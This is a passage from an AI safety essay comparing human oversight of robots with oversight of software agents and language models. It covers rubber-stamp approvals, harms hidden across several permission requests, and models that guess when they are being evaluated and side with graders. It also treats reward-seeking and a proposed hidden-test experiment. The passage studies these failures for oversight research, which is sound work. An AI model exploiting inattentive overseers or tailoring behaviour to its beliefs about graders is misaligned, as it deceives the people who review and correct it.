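However, robots and software agents differ in what happens when the human does nothing. The robot carries on, but the agent waits, which holds up the user's own work. An inattentive user is therefore more likely to approve quickly than to leave no response, as an inattentive robot corrector would. That can be worse for a program that learns from the feedback, because a developer who trains on approvals would count the click as a considered judgement, whereas a missing response might mean that nobody looked.

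An approval rate does not measure how carefully people read requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a session, ten of them harmful. A careful user refuses nine of the harmful requests and five harmless ones. A careless user refuses 14 requests at random, perhaps out of irritation. Both approve 98.6% of requests, but the careless user stops a harmful one in only about one of every seven sessions. The intervention rate in robot training had the same weakness.

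A developer could tell the two users apart by mixing in staged requests. If the developer added 20 clearly harmful requests that could not actually run, the careful user would refuse about 18 and the careless one would usually refuse none. As with staged plug failures, this measures attention only to the kinds of harm the developer thought of.

Permission requests also solve part of the problem in Lang and colleagues' example. The user sees the command, including the part that discards error messages, and could object before anything is hidden. But they would have to read to the end of the line, know what that part does and suspect a problem, even though programmers often discard error messages for harmless reasons. Some harm can't be seen in any single request. Reading a file of passwords may be necessary to set up a program, and uploading a log may be routine, but the two together can leak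 the passwords. Someone correcting a robot has similar difficulty with a mistake that builds up through small errors, but they can see the plug drifting.

### Where the settings differ

A flaw in software can stay hidden for a long time. A program that gives a wrong result for one input in 10,000 has a 99% chance of passing 100 random tests. The overseer can read the code, but needs to understand it at least well enough to notice what is missing. Someone watching a robot usually needs no such expertise to see that it has dropped something or that a plug is not in its slot.

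Whether success can be checked automatically depends on the task more than on whether the system is a robot or a language model. A program can run tests on code and check the final answer to many mathematical problems. It is harder to check automatically that a robot fitted a lid without forcing it, and harder still to judge whether a research summary is misleading. Even where tests exist for language models, reward-seeking is a reason to check whether unintended behavior would also pass them.

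Removing the overseer is a good test for a robot on a bench because the robot can't prepare for it. The test is much harder to set up for a model that can guess when someone is evaluating it. Højmark and colleagues show one model that decided to side with users because it believed graders would reward that, and another that took a grader's stated preference for a trap. They chose these transcripts to illustrate the problem, so the transcripts don't show how common it is. Because of this problem, the researchers used extra training to convey the grader's preferences instead of stating them in the prompt.

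*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at great length about what its environment was really testing, including several layers of guesses about what someone wanted it to think they wanted. Reading such reasoning can help an overseer, and no robot policy in the earlier experiments produced anything comparable. However, a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of its thinking. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

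### Are robots a lenient test?

One could argue that robots are an easy case for oversight, because the results are visible, a separate test of success is often available, and the policy has no information about its overseer. Even so, people correct too late, policies copy people's detours, and a simple lander finds a way to avoid correction without landing. On this view, overseers should do no better with systems whose work is harder to see and which can reason about them, so the robot results give a rough lower limit on the trouble to expect.

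But robots are also harder to oversee in some ways. People correcting a robot have to act quickly with an awkward controller, and often one person supervises a whole training run, whereas a language model can learn from many raters who have more time. Language models also start with a lot of knowledge about what people usually want, which could make up for poor feedback, as a good prior policy did for the lander. If a system has a detailed model of its overseer, it might even help them by using the model to work out what they meant.

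Reward-seeking also may not cause the worst failures right away. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that systems of this broad kind are easier to defend against than systems that scheme toward a goal of their own, because separate copies generally don't share a goal and many would be satisfied with fairly little. It still considers them an enormous risk once they become vastly more capable than people.

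The inference from robots therefore has to be made one error at a time.

| Overseer error or learner's response | How close is the match? | Which setting is probably harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Late reaction | Close only when someone watches an agent live | Robots |
| Clumsy correction | Loose for comparisons, closer for edited code | Robots for control, software where the overseer lacks expertise |
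| Inconsistent judgement | Close | Neither, if many raters are available |
| Missing part of what happened | Close | Software agents |
| Inattention to rare failures | Close in mechanism | Unclear, because the defaults differ |
| Adapting to the overseer through rewards | Close | Language models, because they can tell overseers apart |
| Adapting to beliefs about the grader | None | Language models |

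Robot experiments understate the errors that come from an overseer's incomplete view, because software agents show their overseers less and have more control over what they see. Overseeing a robot also requires faster reactions than reviewing a written answer, so figures such as a takeover delay of several seconds shouldn't be applied to someone who reads at leisure. Robot experiments don't test oversight of a system that acts on a model of its grader, so even a perfect record in them would not be reassuring about such a system.

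An experiment could narrow the disagreement about the remaining errors. Researchers could give a coding agent tasks with thorough hidden tests, train it only on the approval of people who see its logs, and vary how much of the log those people see and how long they have been working. The hidden tests would measure the overseers' errors separately from the agent's, as the seated plug does on the bench. Unlike the plug, the tests would have to be kept out of the agent's reach.
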